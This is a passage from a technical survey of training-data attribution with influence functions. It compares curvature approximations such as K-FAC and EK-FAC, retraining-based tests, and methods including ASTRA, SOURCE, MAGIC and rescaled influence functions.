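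Normalization also helps in searching a large corpus. Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for those that state a given fact. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first, was 0.064 for plain dot products, 0.266 for cosines, and 0.290 for cosines with a curvature matrix built from training gradients. But normalization can favor very short texts. In the factual tests of Sindlinger and colleagues, 22 percent of the top ten results for models trained on Wikipedia were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to normalization, which gives more weight to a single mention when the text is very short.

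### Scores, order and the top of the list

A change of curvature can alter the scores without reordering the examples. If every score doubles, an investigator would still identify the same examples, but would misjudge how many to remove to halve the number of harmful answers.

The order can also change without affecting the top of the list. Rank correlation is a poor guide to whether the top has changed, because it depends mostly on the thousands of examples in the middle. Among 5,900 training examples, the top ten could trade places with the next ten and the rank correlation would still be above 0.9999999. If the top ten stayed in place and all the others were shuffled at random, it would be close to zero. Sindlinger and colleagues found a milder version of the second case, with rank correlations as low as 0.20 between ways of applying K-FAC whose precision in the top ten differed by at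 most 6 percentage points.

Tests of attribution methods differ in the same way. The LDS depends on the scores of all the examples. Choe and colleagues also used a brittleness test, which deletes the highest-scoring examples, retrains the model and measures how much its output changes. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

If an investigator deletes the 500 highest-scoring examples and keeps the other 5,400, a change of curvature matters only if it moves examples between the two groups. Even with exact curvature, the 500 examples with the highest individual scores aren't always the best set to delete. When *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* used plain influence scores to select small sets of clothing images, the images came from only a few classes. A set chosen this way may contain many near-duplicates and miss other sources of the behavior.

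Identifying the one training example most responsible for a behavior is the most fragile use of influence scores, because a single swap at the top of the ranking can change the answer. If the undercover-agent story ranks first under one curvature matrix or reasonable damping value but not under another, the evidence supports only a short list of candidates. Even if it ranks first under both, a narrow lead deserves little confidence when the error in the scores could be larger than the lead.

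Reordering matters less when the investigator wants to identify a type of data, because similar examples can replace one another. Suppose the dataset contains 100 examples like A and 100 like B. If an approximation reordered only the B-like examples and replaced the entire top ten, the investigator would still conclude that advice to lie was responsible. Mistaking the first eigenvalue for 5 moves all 100 A-like examples above all the B-like ones, so the investigator would blame the tone of the advice instead. Reading more of the list would not reveal the mistake, because the top 100 examples would all be like A.

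## Retraining tests on small networks

Changing the curvature matrix can change how training examples are ranked, but researchers can't tell from algebra alone which ranking is closer to what retraining would produce. To find out, they need a network small enough to compute its exact Hessian and retrain it thousands of times. Hong and colleagues ran such a test on five matrices, adding one approximation at a time from the Hessian to K-FAC. More accurate matrices generally predicted retraining better. However, the approximation that most distorted the matrix was often not the one that most reduced attribution accuracy.

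### The experiment

The dataset contains 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. Hong and colleagues trained on 1,617 of them and used 179 others as queries. Their networks consist of fully connected layers with tanh activations. Tanh is curved, so the residual R, the difference between the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix G, doesn't vanish within a layer the way it would with ReLU.

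They varied three properties of the networks:

- Training length: 10, 100 or 1,000 passes through the data (epochs), with eight layers of 16 units.
- Depth: one, four or eight layers of 16 units, trained for 100 epochs.
- Width: one layer of 32, 64 or 128 units, trained for 100 epochs.

The eight-layer network trained for 100 epochs belongs to both the training-length and the depth series, so there are eight distinct settings. Even the widest network has about 10,000 parameters, so its Hessian has about 100 million entries and fits in memory.

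Each setting has 5,000 networks, 50 for each of 100 random halves of the training set, which makes about 40,000 across all settings. Even at the noise ratio of 3.43 that Vary and colleagues estimated for an image classifier, noise would shrink a correlation measured with 50 runs per subset by only about 3 percent.

#### The pseudo-inverse

Hong and colleagues used a pseudo-inverse instead of damping. Their pseudo-inverse inverted only the eigenvalues above 0.0001 in absolute value and set the other inverses to zero.

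This hard threshold can bias the comparison between matrices. An eigenvalue of 0.00011 has an inverse of about 9,100, while the pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse of 0.00009 with zero. If two matrices put the same direction on opposite sides of the threshold, that direction could dominate the scores from one matrix and have no effect on the scores from the other. With damping of 0.0001, the same two eigenvalues would have inverses of about 4,800 and 5,300. The pseudo-inverse also keeps large negative eigenvalues, so negative curvature can still cause sign errors in scores computed with the Hessian.

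#### The measure of matrix error

To measure how far an approximate matrix C is from the Hessian H, they computed

error = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖H C⁺ vᵢ − vᵢ‖² / ‖vᵢ‖²

where vᵢ is the gradient of training example i and C⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of C. If C were a perfect substitute for an invertible Hessian, multiplying a gradient by C⁺ and then by H would return the same gradient, and the error would be zero. They could not compare C⁺ with H⁻¹ directly, because the Hessians of these networks are singular or nearly so. For the same reason, even the exact Hessian can have an error above zero, since its pseudo-inverse discards the part of each gradient that lies in the ignored directions.

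### Which matrices predicted retraining best

The Hessian had the highest LDS or roughly tied with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The block-diagonal Gauss-Newton matrix, which ignores interactions between parameters in different layers, came next, followed by EK-FAC and then K-FAC. Matrix error rose in the same order, from the Hessian to K-FAC.

The one visible exception is the network trained for 10 epochs, where EK-FAC did slightly better than the block-diagonal matrix it approximates. This may be noise, because the confidence intervals are wide for deep networks and short training.

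With longer training, the LDS rose and then leveled off. The differences in LDS between methods also shrank, so a more accurate matrix improved the score less after 1,000 epochs than after 10. Greater depth lowered the LDS and raised the matrix error for every method, while width had a smaller effect.

Hong and colleagues plot the LDS values and tabulate each of the four steps' share of the total loss from the Hessian to K-FAC. In each cell below, the first number is the step's percentage of the increase in matrix error, and the second is its percentage of the lost LDS. The averages in the last row weight every setting equally.

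| Layers, units, epochs | Hessian to Gauss-Newton | Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | EK-FAC to K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 16, 10 | 4 / 72 | 7 / 13 | 30 / −2 | 60 / 18 |
| 8, 16, 100 | 3 / 19 | 13 / 26 | 27 / 30 | 58 / 24 |
| 8, 16, 1,000 | 0 / 5 | 8 / 47 | 51 / 9 | 41 / 39 |
| 4, 16, 100 | 0 / 40 | 9 / 25 | 39 / 12 | 52 / 24 |
| 1, 16, 100 | 0 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 29 / 34 | 65 / 46 |
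| 1, 32, 100 | 1 / 12 | 20 / 47 | 9 / 10 | 70 / 31 |
| 1, 64, 100 | 4 / 19 | 22 / 25 | 39 / 21 | 35 / 35 |
| 1, 128, 100 | 9 / 14 | 20 / 43 | 26 / 10 | 45 / 32 |
| Average | 3 / 24 | 13 / 29 | 31 / 15 | 53 / 31 |

At 10 epochs, dropping the residual caused about 72 percent of the accuracy that K-FAC lost relative to the Hessian. The paper's text describes this as a drop of about 72 percentage points, but the LDS figures add up to 100 in every setting, apart from rounding, so they must be shares of the total drop in LDS. A large share can still be a small drop, especially at 1,000 epochs, where the methods were close together.

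### Do the eigenvalues cause most of the damage?

K-FAC uses products of the eigenvalues of two small matrices in place of the measured eigenvalues in EK-FAC. According to the abstract, the mismatch between these eigenvalues accounts for most of both the matrix error and the lost attribution accuracy.

The table mostly supports the claim about matrix error. The eigenvalue step adds the largest share of the error in six of the eight settings, and more than half of it in five. The step from the block-diagonal matrix to EK-FAC adds more in the other two, which are the network trained for 1,000 epochs and the one with 64 units.

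The claim about attribution accuracy doesn't hold, because the eigenvalue step accounts for less than half of the lost LDS in every setting. Its highest share is 46 percent, in the network with one layer of 16 units, and it is the largest of the four steps in only two settings. Its average share is 31 percent, slightly more than the 29 percent for separating the layers.

The approximation step that reduced attribution quality the most varied with the setting. Dropping the residual did the most damage at 10 epochs, and also in the four-layer network at 100 epochs, where it caused 40 percent of the reduction. Separating the layers did the most damage at 1,000 epochs and in the one-layer networks with 32 and 128 units. In the eight-layer network at 100 epochs, no step caused more than about 30 percent of the reduction.

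These results still favor EK-FAC over K-FAC, because correcting the eigenvalues improved the LDS in all eight settings. In their work on inverse-Hessian-vector products, Wang and colleagues also report that the correction improves influence estimates. But in every setting, EK-FAC recovered less than half of the accuracy that K-FAC lost relative to the Hessian.

The shares also depend on the order of the steps. Hong and colleagues always dropped the residual before separating the layers. Part of the residual connects weights in different layers, so in the opposite order, some of the loss attributed to dropping the residual could instead be attributed to separating the layers.

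### Why matrix error and attribution error differ

The measure of matrix error doesn't include the query, and it penalizes some mistakes far more than others. The table compares two made-up approximations with the exact matrix, using the earlier example with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in the other, a query gradient of (1, 1), and two training examples with gradients A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 1).

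| Eigenvalues used | Matrix error | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1 (exact) | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 81 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 and 20 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Dividing both eigenvalues by ten produces a very large matrix error but leaves the LDS and the order of A and B unchanged. Raising only the smaller eigenvalue to 20 produces a matrix error of less than 1 but puts the wrong example first.

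The two errors differ so much because the measure penalizes underestimates of curvature much more than overestimates. If an approximation keeps the right eigenvectors but underestimates the curvature in one direction by a factor of ten, a gradient in that direction has an error of 81. A tenfold overestimate gives an error of 0.81, and no overestimate can give an error above 1. But overestimating curvature is what hides an influential example. If K-FAC almost completely suppressed the influence of one strange example out of 1,617, that example would add at most about 1/1,617 to the average error in this simple case. Badly underestimated directions may also explain part of K-FAC's large share of matrix error.

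#### Dropping the residual

At 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with G accounted for only 4 percent of the matrix error but 72 percent of the lost LDS. A difference in sign could explain this. If a direction has a curvature of −0.1 in the Hessian and 0.1 in G, its contributions to the influence scores have opposite signs under the two matrices. But the matrix error for a gradient in that direction is only 4, compared with 81 when the curvature is underestimated tenfold.

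The Hessian's better performance here is surprising, because negative curvature can cause sign errors in an unconverged network. Two features of the test may have put G at a disadvantage. First, G is the correct matrix for the PBRF, which describes a small adjustment to the finished model, but the LDS comes from retraining from scratch on half the data. Second, the test used no damping, so any direction in which G has a tiny eigenvalue just above the threshold gets a very large weight. Repeating the comparison on the same networks with damping would show how much of the gap comes from the residual itself.

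The residual's share of the Hessian fell sharply as training continued, then leveled off. This fits its share of the drop in LDS, which fell from 72 percent at 10 epochs to 19 percent at 100 epochs and 5 percent at 1,000.

#### Separating the layers

Hong and colleagues measured the coupling between layers as the size of the entries of G that pair weights from different layers, relative to the size of all of G, where size is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Coupling increased strongly with depth, despite the common expectation that G is nearly block-diagonal for classifiers.

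A chain of single weights shows why depth could have this effect. Suppose the output is the input times d weights, one per layer, and the input and every weight are 1. Every entry of G is then 1, but separating the layers keeps only the diagonal. The coupling is √(1 − 1/d), or 0.71 for two layers and 0.94 for eight. In the direction that raises all the weights equally, the curvature is d in G but only 1 after the layers are separated. If the residual is negligible, a gradient in this direction therefore has a matrix error of (d − 1)², which is 1 for two layers and 49 for eight.

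In this chain, however, every training gradient points in the same direction, so separating the layers multiplies every influence score by d and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change only if training examples differ in how they affect the layers. In a real network, one example might mostly change the early layers while another changes all of them together. Separating the layers then exaggerates the influence of the second example, whose effects on different layers reinforce one another, and the two may swap places in the ranking.

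Separating the layers accounted for 9 percent of the lost LDS at depth one, 25 percent at depth four and 26 percent at depth eight. Hong and colleagues conclude that attribution is more sensitive to this step in deeper networks. The width series weakens that conclusion because the same step accounted for 47 percent of the lost LDS in a one-layer network with 32 units and 43 percent in one with 128, although width affected coupling much less than depth did.

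Comparisons across training lengths need similar caution. Coupling between layers fell slightly during training, but separating the layers accounted for 13 percent of the lost LDS at 10 epochs and 47 percent at 1,000. By then, dropping the residual no longer reduced accuracy much, so less LDS was lost overall and the other steps made up a larger share of the loss.

#### Using the wrong eigenvectors

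EK-FAC replaces the true eigenvectors of each layer's block in the block-diagonal matrix with those of K-FAC. Hong and colleagues compared the top fifth of the eigenvectors and found that the match improved during training and worsened with depth.

In the digit networks, the step that gives EK-FAC the wrong eigenvectors caused between 9 and 51 percent of the matrix error. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) leaves this step out of its error analysis by assuming that EK-FAC has exactly the same eigenvectors as G, so that only the eigenvalues can be wrong. The paper argues that EK-FAC's error for large models is much smaller than that of the iterative solver LiSSA, but an analysis without this step can't establish that EK-FAC is more accurate.

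Wrong eigenvectors also don't always harm the ranking in proportion to the matrix error they cause. At 1,000 epochs, they accounted for 51 percent of the matrix error, the largest share of any step, but only 9 percent of the lost LDS. In the network with one layer of 16 units, they accounted for 29 percent of the error and 34 percent of the lost LDS.

#### A precise answer to the wrong problem

Numerical checks can miss whether a curvature correction has much effect. When Yao and colleagues applied the inverse of their 32-example empirical Fisher, the solution was accurate to about one part in a million, and rankings based on separate sets of examples had a correlation of 0.993. But the scores were close to plain gradient similarity because the correction changed so little.

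### How far the results apply

All eight settings use the same small set of digit images and fully connected networks. Convolutional networks and transformers reuse weights at many positions, which changes the structure of the curvature. Wang and colleagues found that EK-FAC does worse on convolutional networks than on fully connected ones, so how much each approximation step hurts attribution may well differ between architectures. Comparisons such as the one by Sindlinger and colleagues, who tested three curvature choices on language models, give more direct evidence about text.

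The career-advice ranking used EK-FAC, so it may have lost accuracy at three of the four steps: dropping the residual, separating the layers and using K-FAC's eigenvectors. The digit experiments are not a reliable guide to the size of any loss, because a seven-billion-parameter model with a fine-tuned adapter differs from these networks in size, architecture and starting point, and its EK-FAC scores use damping.

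The effect of width shows how hard it is to extrapolate from small networks. In theory, very wide networks behave almost linearly during training, which would make the residual unimportant. But as the one-layer networks widened from 16 to 128 units, the residual's share of the matrix error rose steadily from 0.1 to 9 percent. The residual itself changed little, so its share may have risen because the other errors shrank. Even the 128-unit networks are much narrower than those the theory describes.

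Hong and colleagues tested only one threshold for the pseudo-inverse and did not repeat the comparison with damping. They suggest varying the threshold from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² and the damping from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹. This would be valuable because most practical methods use damping, and enough damping makes all curvature matrices produce similar rankings. The gaps between the five matrices could narrow, and their order could change.

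Their networks also had no weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), exact-Hessian scores for a small network trained on iris flower measurements had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true effects with weight decay, but only 0.508 without it. Weight decay adds a constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, as damping does, but it also changes the trained model. The lower correlation shows that even the exact Hessian doesn't guarantee accurate attribution. Hong and colleagues cite a later study that attributes part of this fragility to the test's design and finds that regularization alone doesn't solve it.

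### Finding mislabeled images

Ranking examples by self-influence to find wrong labels is a popular test of influence functions, partly because it requires no retraining on subsets.

Finding mislabeled examples by self-influence depends less on accurate curvature than predicting the effect of retraining does. For a fixed curvature matrix, self-influence grows with the square of the gradient's length. Mislabeled examples have large gradients, so they will rank near the top under many matrices. Even the identity matrix can work, because self-influence is then the squared length of the gradient. Cosine similarity fails completely because the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1, which gives every example the same score.

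*dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on 5,000 images of handwritten digits, using a logistic regression and a small neural network with 110,000 parameters. Most methods detected wrong labels better than chance in both models, and some were nearly perfect. In the paper's coarse ratings for neural networks, the plain gradient dot product received the same mark as influence functions computed with conjugate gradient or LiSSA, on both label detection and the LDS.

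Their summary table rates the explicitly inverted Hessian as no better than chance for neural networks, but this is not evidence that the exact matrix performs badly, because the computation ran out of memory on the small network. TRAK did best on the small network when it averaged over 50 models. On the logistic regression, TRAK with a single model did worse than influence functions, so averaging probably explains much of its advantage.

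Zhu and Cangelosi also looked for errors in the original MNIST labels. Of the 20 images with the highest self-influence, they judged 16 to be mislabeled or ambiguous. They did not compare curvature matrices on this task.

On the small network that Deng and colleagues tested, most methods found mislabeled images, but none predicted the results of leave-one-out retraining well.

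## More accurate solvers and methods that follow the training run

In the digit networks, EK-FAC lost accuracy partly because it separates the layers and uses K-FAC's eigenvectors. Both errors disappear if we keep the full Gauss-Newton matrix G and solve the damped equation

(G + λI) v = q

where q is the query gradient. The solution v is the inverse-Hessian-vector product that the influence scores need. Iterative solvers can approach it without forming G, at the price of more computation for every query. Even an exact solution leaves some errors in place, because the equation describes only the end of training.

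### The Neumann iteration

Koh and Liang solved the equation with LiSSA, which is based on the Neumann series. For any number a between 0 and 2, 1/a equals 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² and so on. The same series inverts a matrix whose eigenvalues all lie in that range, and multiplying G + λI by a small step size α puts them there. In practice, the solver starts with a guess for v and repeats the update

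v ← v + α [q − (G + λI) v]

The bracket contains the part of q that the current v does not account for. LiSSA estimates the product of G and v from a random batch of training examples and averages several runs to reduce the noise. Conjugate gradient performs poorly with such noise.

Each step removes a fraction α(σ + λ) of the remaining error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ. The steepest direction limits α, so the flat directions converge slowly. In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1, a solver starting from zero with a step size of 0.009 gets within 1 percent of the answer in 2 steps along the steep direction and 510 along the flat one. In Li and colleagues' image classifier, the largest damped eigenvalue was 271,000 times the smallest, so the flattest direction could take more than a million steps. Bao and colleagues report that neither LiSSA nor conjugate gradient gave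 usable influence estimates in a practical amount of time.

### EK-FAC as a starting point

Wang and colleagues, in their work on inverse-Hessian-vector products, combined the two approaches in an algorithm called ASTRA. It uses EK-FAC as a preconditioner, a rough inverse that rescales each step:

v ← v + α (P + λI)⁻¹ [q − (G + λI) v]

Here P is the EK-FAC approximation of G. If v starts at zero and α is 1, the first step gives (P + λI)⁻¹q, which is the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it. The updates stop changing v only when the bracket is zero, so errors in P affect the speed of the solver but not the solution it approaches.

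Preconditioning also makes the step size easier to choose. In tests on four datasets, the best step size for the plain iteration ranged from 0.01 to 1, and accuracy depended strongly on the choice. For ASTRA, 0.01 was best on all four datasets, and LDS usually leveled off within 200 steps.

The curve can level off before the solver has converged in every direction. In the earlier example where EK-FAC had the wrong eigenvectors, the correct damped inverse in one direction was 10, but EK-FAC used 0.24. Starting from EK-FAC's answer with a step size of 0.01, 200 steps raise the value only to 0.71. The solver progresses most slowly in the directions where EK-FAC most overestimates the curvature, and therefore where EK-FAC is most likely to miss an influential example.

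How much the extra computation matters depends on the size of the training set. For the language model in their experiments, Wang and colleagues used 300 steps with batches of 16 sequences, or 4,800 sequences per query. That is about one pass through the 4,656 sequences in the training data. The extra computation would be similar for a set of 5,900 examples of career advice. For a pretraining corpus, it would be negligible next to computing the training gradients.

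### How much a better solution helps

To test whether the extra steps improve attribution, Wang and colleagues retrained 41,000 models in seven settings. In each setting, they drew 100 random halves of the training data and averaged the results for each half over 10 to 100 runs.

| Data | Training examples | Network | Models retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete (regression) | 896 | Fully connected | 10,000 |
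| Parkinsons (regression) | 5,280 | Fully connected | 10,000 |
| MNIST | 6,144 | Fully connected | 5,000 |
| FashionMNIST | 6,144 | Fully connected | 5,000 |
| FashionMNIST, 30% random labels, 3 epochs | 6,144 | Fully connected | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | ResNet-9 (convolutional) | 5,000 |
| WikiText-2 | 4,656 | GPT-2 | 1,000 |

ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting. Both used the same damping, so the gain comes from solving the same equation more accurately. With a single model, ASTRA's LDS was about 0.5 in many settings. Averaging influence scores over models trained with different random seeds often raised it to 0.6.

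The gain was largest for the convolutional network, where ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6 and EK-FAC reached 0.25. If the 0.25 comes from a single model, averaging accounts for part of this gap. But EK-FAC can also be expected to do badly here because it needs two further assumptions for convolutional layers. These layers apply the same weights at every position in an image, so EK-FAC has to assume that the gradients at different positions are uncorrelated and that their statistics are the same everywhere.

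Averaging across models helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. This makes sense if EK-FAC's structural errors are similar in every model, because averaging can cancel only errors that differ between models. On FashionMNIST, the benefit of a better solution became much clearer after averaging, which suggests that randomness in training was the larger problem there.

#### The contribution of flat directions

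Wang and colleagues traced the source of the gain by running both solvers on one query each from MNIST and FashionMNIST, with the damping lowered to 0.0001. At each stage they kept only the part of v along eigenvectors with eigenvalues above a threshold, and computed the LDS from it. The thresholds ran from 0.1 down to 0.00001.

Keeping only the steep directions lowered the LDS substantially. The steep directions converged first, and the LDS kept rising as the solvers made progress along flatter ones. A method that discards flat directions, or damps them heavily, therefore loses information that helps predict retraining. The experiment used EK-FAC's eigenvectors as the directions because the true ones were infeasible to compute, so the boundaries between steep and flat are approximate.

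#### The 2023 comparison with the PBRF

Earlier evidence had suggested that EK-FAC lost little accuracy. In the 2023 comparison by Grosse and colleagues, its influence estimates matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA's did, and both matched it better than gradient similarity did.

However, this is a weaker test than retraining. It mainly checks how well a method solves the damped Gauss-Newton equation, not whether the equation predicts how training on different data would have changed the model. In the tests of Bae and colleagues, scores that closely matched the PBRF barely predicted the results of retraining from scratch. The tie between the solvers also doesn't prove that EK-FAC was accurate. Both may have had errors of similar size, LiSSA from stopping too early and EK-FAC from using the wrong structure.

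### Differentiating through training

Unrolled differentiation drops the assumption that everything relevant is visible in the finished model. Suppose training uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate η. If an example z gets a little extra weight, it shifts the parameters at every step that uses it, and each later step changes that shift. The total effect after T steps is

dθ_T/dε = −Σₖ η (I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{k+1}) ∇L(z, θₖ)

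where the sum runs over the steps k that use z, ε is its extra weight in those steps, and Hⱼ is the Hessian of the batch loss at step j. The formula contains products of curvature matrices but no inverse.

It also accounts for when the model saw an example. With curvatures of 100 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.009, each later step multiplies the steep part of the shift by 0.1 and the flat part by 0.991. After ten steps, 91 percent of the flat part remains, but almost none of the steep part does. An influence function uses only the final model, so it can't distinguish an example from the last batch from one the model saw much earlier.

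If the curvature and the gradient of z stay constant, the sum over steps is a Neumann series. Training for K steps then acts on z's gradient like K steps of a Neumann solver, which is roughly the same as damping of 1/(ηK). Damping can therefore represent unfinished training as well as serve as a numerical fix.

#### SOURCE

SOURCE, which Juhan Bae and three colleagues introduced in 2024, makes this calculation cheaper by dividing training into a few segments, usually three. Within each segment it treats the average Gauss-Newton matrix and the average gradient of each example as constant. As Wang and colleagues explain, an example's effect within segment ℓ is then approximately

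(G_ℓ + I/(η_ℓK_ℓ))⁻¹ g_ℓ

where K_ℓ is the number of steps in the segment. SOURCE next shrinks this effect to account for the later segments, most strongly in steep directions, and adds up the results. It normally uses EK-FAC for the matrices.

The length of training and the learning rate now determine the damping. Wang and colleagues also used the resulting values for ordinary influence functions. On FashionMNIST, the damping was 0.0052 for the full 20-epoch run and 0.10 for the three-epoch run with random labels, which also had a lower learning rate. The shorter run had less time to change the parameters along flat directions, so its higher damping gives those directions less weight.

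Using ASTRA to improve the solution within each segment raised the LDS of SOURCE in most settings. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that approximating the shrinkage between segments more accurately helped, so they used EK-FAC for that part.

#### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative through the whole training run. It starts with the query gradient at the final model and works backward. At each training step, it reloads the parameters and the batch, records how the weight of each example in the batch affected the query through that step, and carries the remaining derivative back to the previous step. Each example's influence is the sum of its recorded effects. The calculation includes the exact curvature of the loss at every step and the optimizer's update rule, so it doesn't require choosing a curvature matrix.

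In practice, one query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, this took 15 minutes on one GPU, much less than TRAK or EK-FAC needed for a single query. But a thousand separate queries would require a thousand of these computations, while a query that combines many answers into one number, like the misalignment query of Paulo and colleagues, requires only one.

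Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to estimate influences for many queries with fewer passes. Each pass measures a chosen mixture of queries, and their method SPELL reconstructs the individual influences from these measurements. With 50 passes for 500 queries, SPELL's LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.34, compared with 0.91 for 500 separate passes. A second method, MAGE, reconstructed the influences with much less error, but its LDS was only 0.24. A few queries with large influences dominate the total error, whereas the LDS weights every query equally.

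MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) modifies them so that they are, and calculates such derivatives for models with up to two billion parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point often makes the rest of training smooth enough, but the attribution then leaves out the data used in those steps. If a model came from a run that wasn't smooth, the investigator can explain only a modified version of it.

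The investigator must also have saved the training run's intermediate states or be able to repeat the run. If a developer published only a model's final parameters, MAGIC and SOURCE can attribute the model's behavior to later fine-tuning data but not to the original training data.

### Four methods on the same fine-tuning run

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods using their open-source attribution library of the same name. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, chose 50 test passages as queries, and retrained the model 400 times on subsets of the data. The setup follows an experiment by Ilyas and Engstrom.

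| Method | Part of training it uses | LDS | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step | 0.983 | ±0.005 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 | ±0.039 |
| EK-FAC | Final model | 0.257 | ±0.015 |
| TrackStar | Final model | 0.184 | ±0.015 |

The ranking matches how closely each method follows training, but the gaps have several causes. TrackStar compresses the gradients to 1,024 numbers per module, while EK-FAC uses them at full size. TrackStar also builds its curvature matrix from the observed labels and scales each gradient to length 1, which discards differences in size that matter when the LDS adds up scores. The gap between 0.257 and 0.184 therefore reflects these differences as well as the curvature approximation. It is also weak evidence of how well the two methods would find the source of a particular fact, the task Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar for.

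SOURCE's lead over EK-FAC suggests that information from earlier in training helps. MAGIC's lead over SOURCE is harder to interpret. It partly reflects that SOURCE divides the run into segments, approximates the curvature and simplifies the optimizer. But SOURCE also estimates the average effect over random orderings of the data, while MAGIC estimates the effect for one particular ordering.

### One run or the average of many

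Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the initialization and the order of the data, so that every retrained model differed from the original only in the examples removed. They call this single-model attribution. Writing f for the query value after retraining on a given subset and f̂ for the prediction, they split the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

The expectation is over the randomness in training. A better attribution method can reduce the first term, but no method can predict the second from the data. Fixing the randomness makes the second term zero.

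With 1 percent of the training data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter. The best of the older methods had an LDS of about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and none of them did better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, whereas the scores from EK-FAC and TRAK were off by at least a factor of ten.

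These results are not comparable with ASTRA's 0.5 to 0.6, because Wang and colleagues removed half the data and averaged over random runs. Holding the randomness fixed matters especially when few examples are removed. If the effects of examples are additive, the variance due to which examples are removed is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction removed. Removing 1 percent then produces about a twenty-fifth of the variance of removing half, so random differences between runs could easily hide it.

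Averaging is no substitute if it covers only a few runs. For Vary and colleagues' image classifier, even a perfect prediction of the average outcome would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with single retraining runs. A similar cause may partly explain EK-FAC's low LDS in the fixed-run tests. An example's effect can depend on which other examples were in its batch, and a method that uses only the final model can't account for this.

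Single-run attributions can help explain why one existing model gives harmful answers, but cleaning a dataset before training another model requires each example's average effect across runs, because an example that mattered in the first run may not matter in the next. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging single-run predictions over several seeds would also provide this average effect, but would take correspondingly more compute.

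### Removing many examples at once

MAGIC gives the exact derivative for a tiny change in the examples' weights, but deleting an example reduces its weight to zero. The more examples an investigator removes, the less reliable it is to add up their separate effects. Chen and colleagues measured this with 300 retrained models for each fraction removed. On CIFAR-10, the LDS of the exact influences fell from 0.91 with 1 percent of the data removed to 0.78 with 5 percent. When they fine-tuned a language model with 92 million parameters on short stories, the LDS stayed above 0.99 at both fractions.

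This is encouraging for fine-tuning, but the removed examples were chosen at random. Investigators usually want to remove the highest-scoring examples, which may resemble one another. Quirke and colleagues tested this kind of removal on a seven-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on text that included biosecurity material. They used MAGIC to score each token's contribution to the model's performance on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10 percent of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10 percent. The ranking identified tokens that affected the loss, but this result doesn't show how accurately MAGIC predicted the size of the effect.

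*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) explains why influence functions often underestimate the effect of removing examples. Removing an example also removes its contribution to the curvature, which lets the model change more easily. The rescaled score accounts for this by dividing by the curvature of the remaining data, rather than that of the full dataset as the ordinary score does. For a logistic regression, this amounts to multiplying the ordinary score by 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage, the share of the curvature in its own direction that it supplies. An example that supplies 90 percent of that curvature gets ten times its ordinary score. Because leverage varies between examples, rescaling can also change their ranking.

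They tested this with logistic regressions on image, audio and text data, removing between 0.1 and 5 percent of the examples. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect, while the rescaled scores were close to the results of retraining. The difference was large when the model had many parameters relative to the number of examples, and small under a strong penalty on large weights. Rescaling also better predicted the effect of removing a mislabeled image that they had planted in the training data.

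However, the rescaled method still adds up individual effects. Suppose a model has one weight w, a penalty of 0.05w², and two identical training examples with a target of 21. If the loss for each example is ½(w − 21)², the trained weight is 20.

| Examples removed | Actual fall in w | Ordinary influence | Rescaled influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Both | 20 | 0.95 | 1.82 |

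Rescaling is exact for one deletion but badly wrong for two. The weight stays near 20 after the first deletion because the other copy remains, then falls to zero after the second because only the penalty is left. The curvature matrix is exact in this example and training has converged, so neither ASTRA nor MAGIC would do better than the ordinary influence function. Rubinstein and Hopkins's theorem for their method assumes that different examples affect the model in nearly unrelated ways, which rules out near-duplicates like these.

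For a group of similar harmful examples, retraining without the whole group is therefore a safer test than adding up their scores.

### Sampling instead of inverting

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, estimate influence without inverting the Hessian or following the training run. They add noise to the finished model's parameters and observe which losses rise and fall together. If the loss on a training example tends to be high when the query loss is high, giving that example more weight should lower both.

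In detail, they sample parameters w from a distribution proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, w) − (γ/2) ‖w − θ₀‖²)

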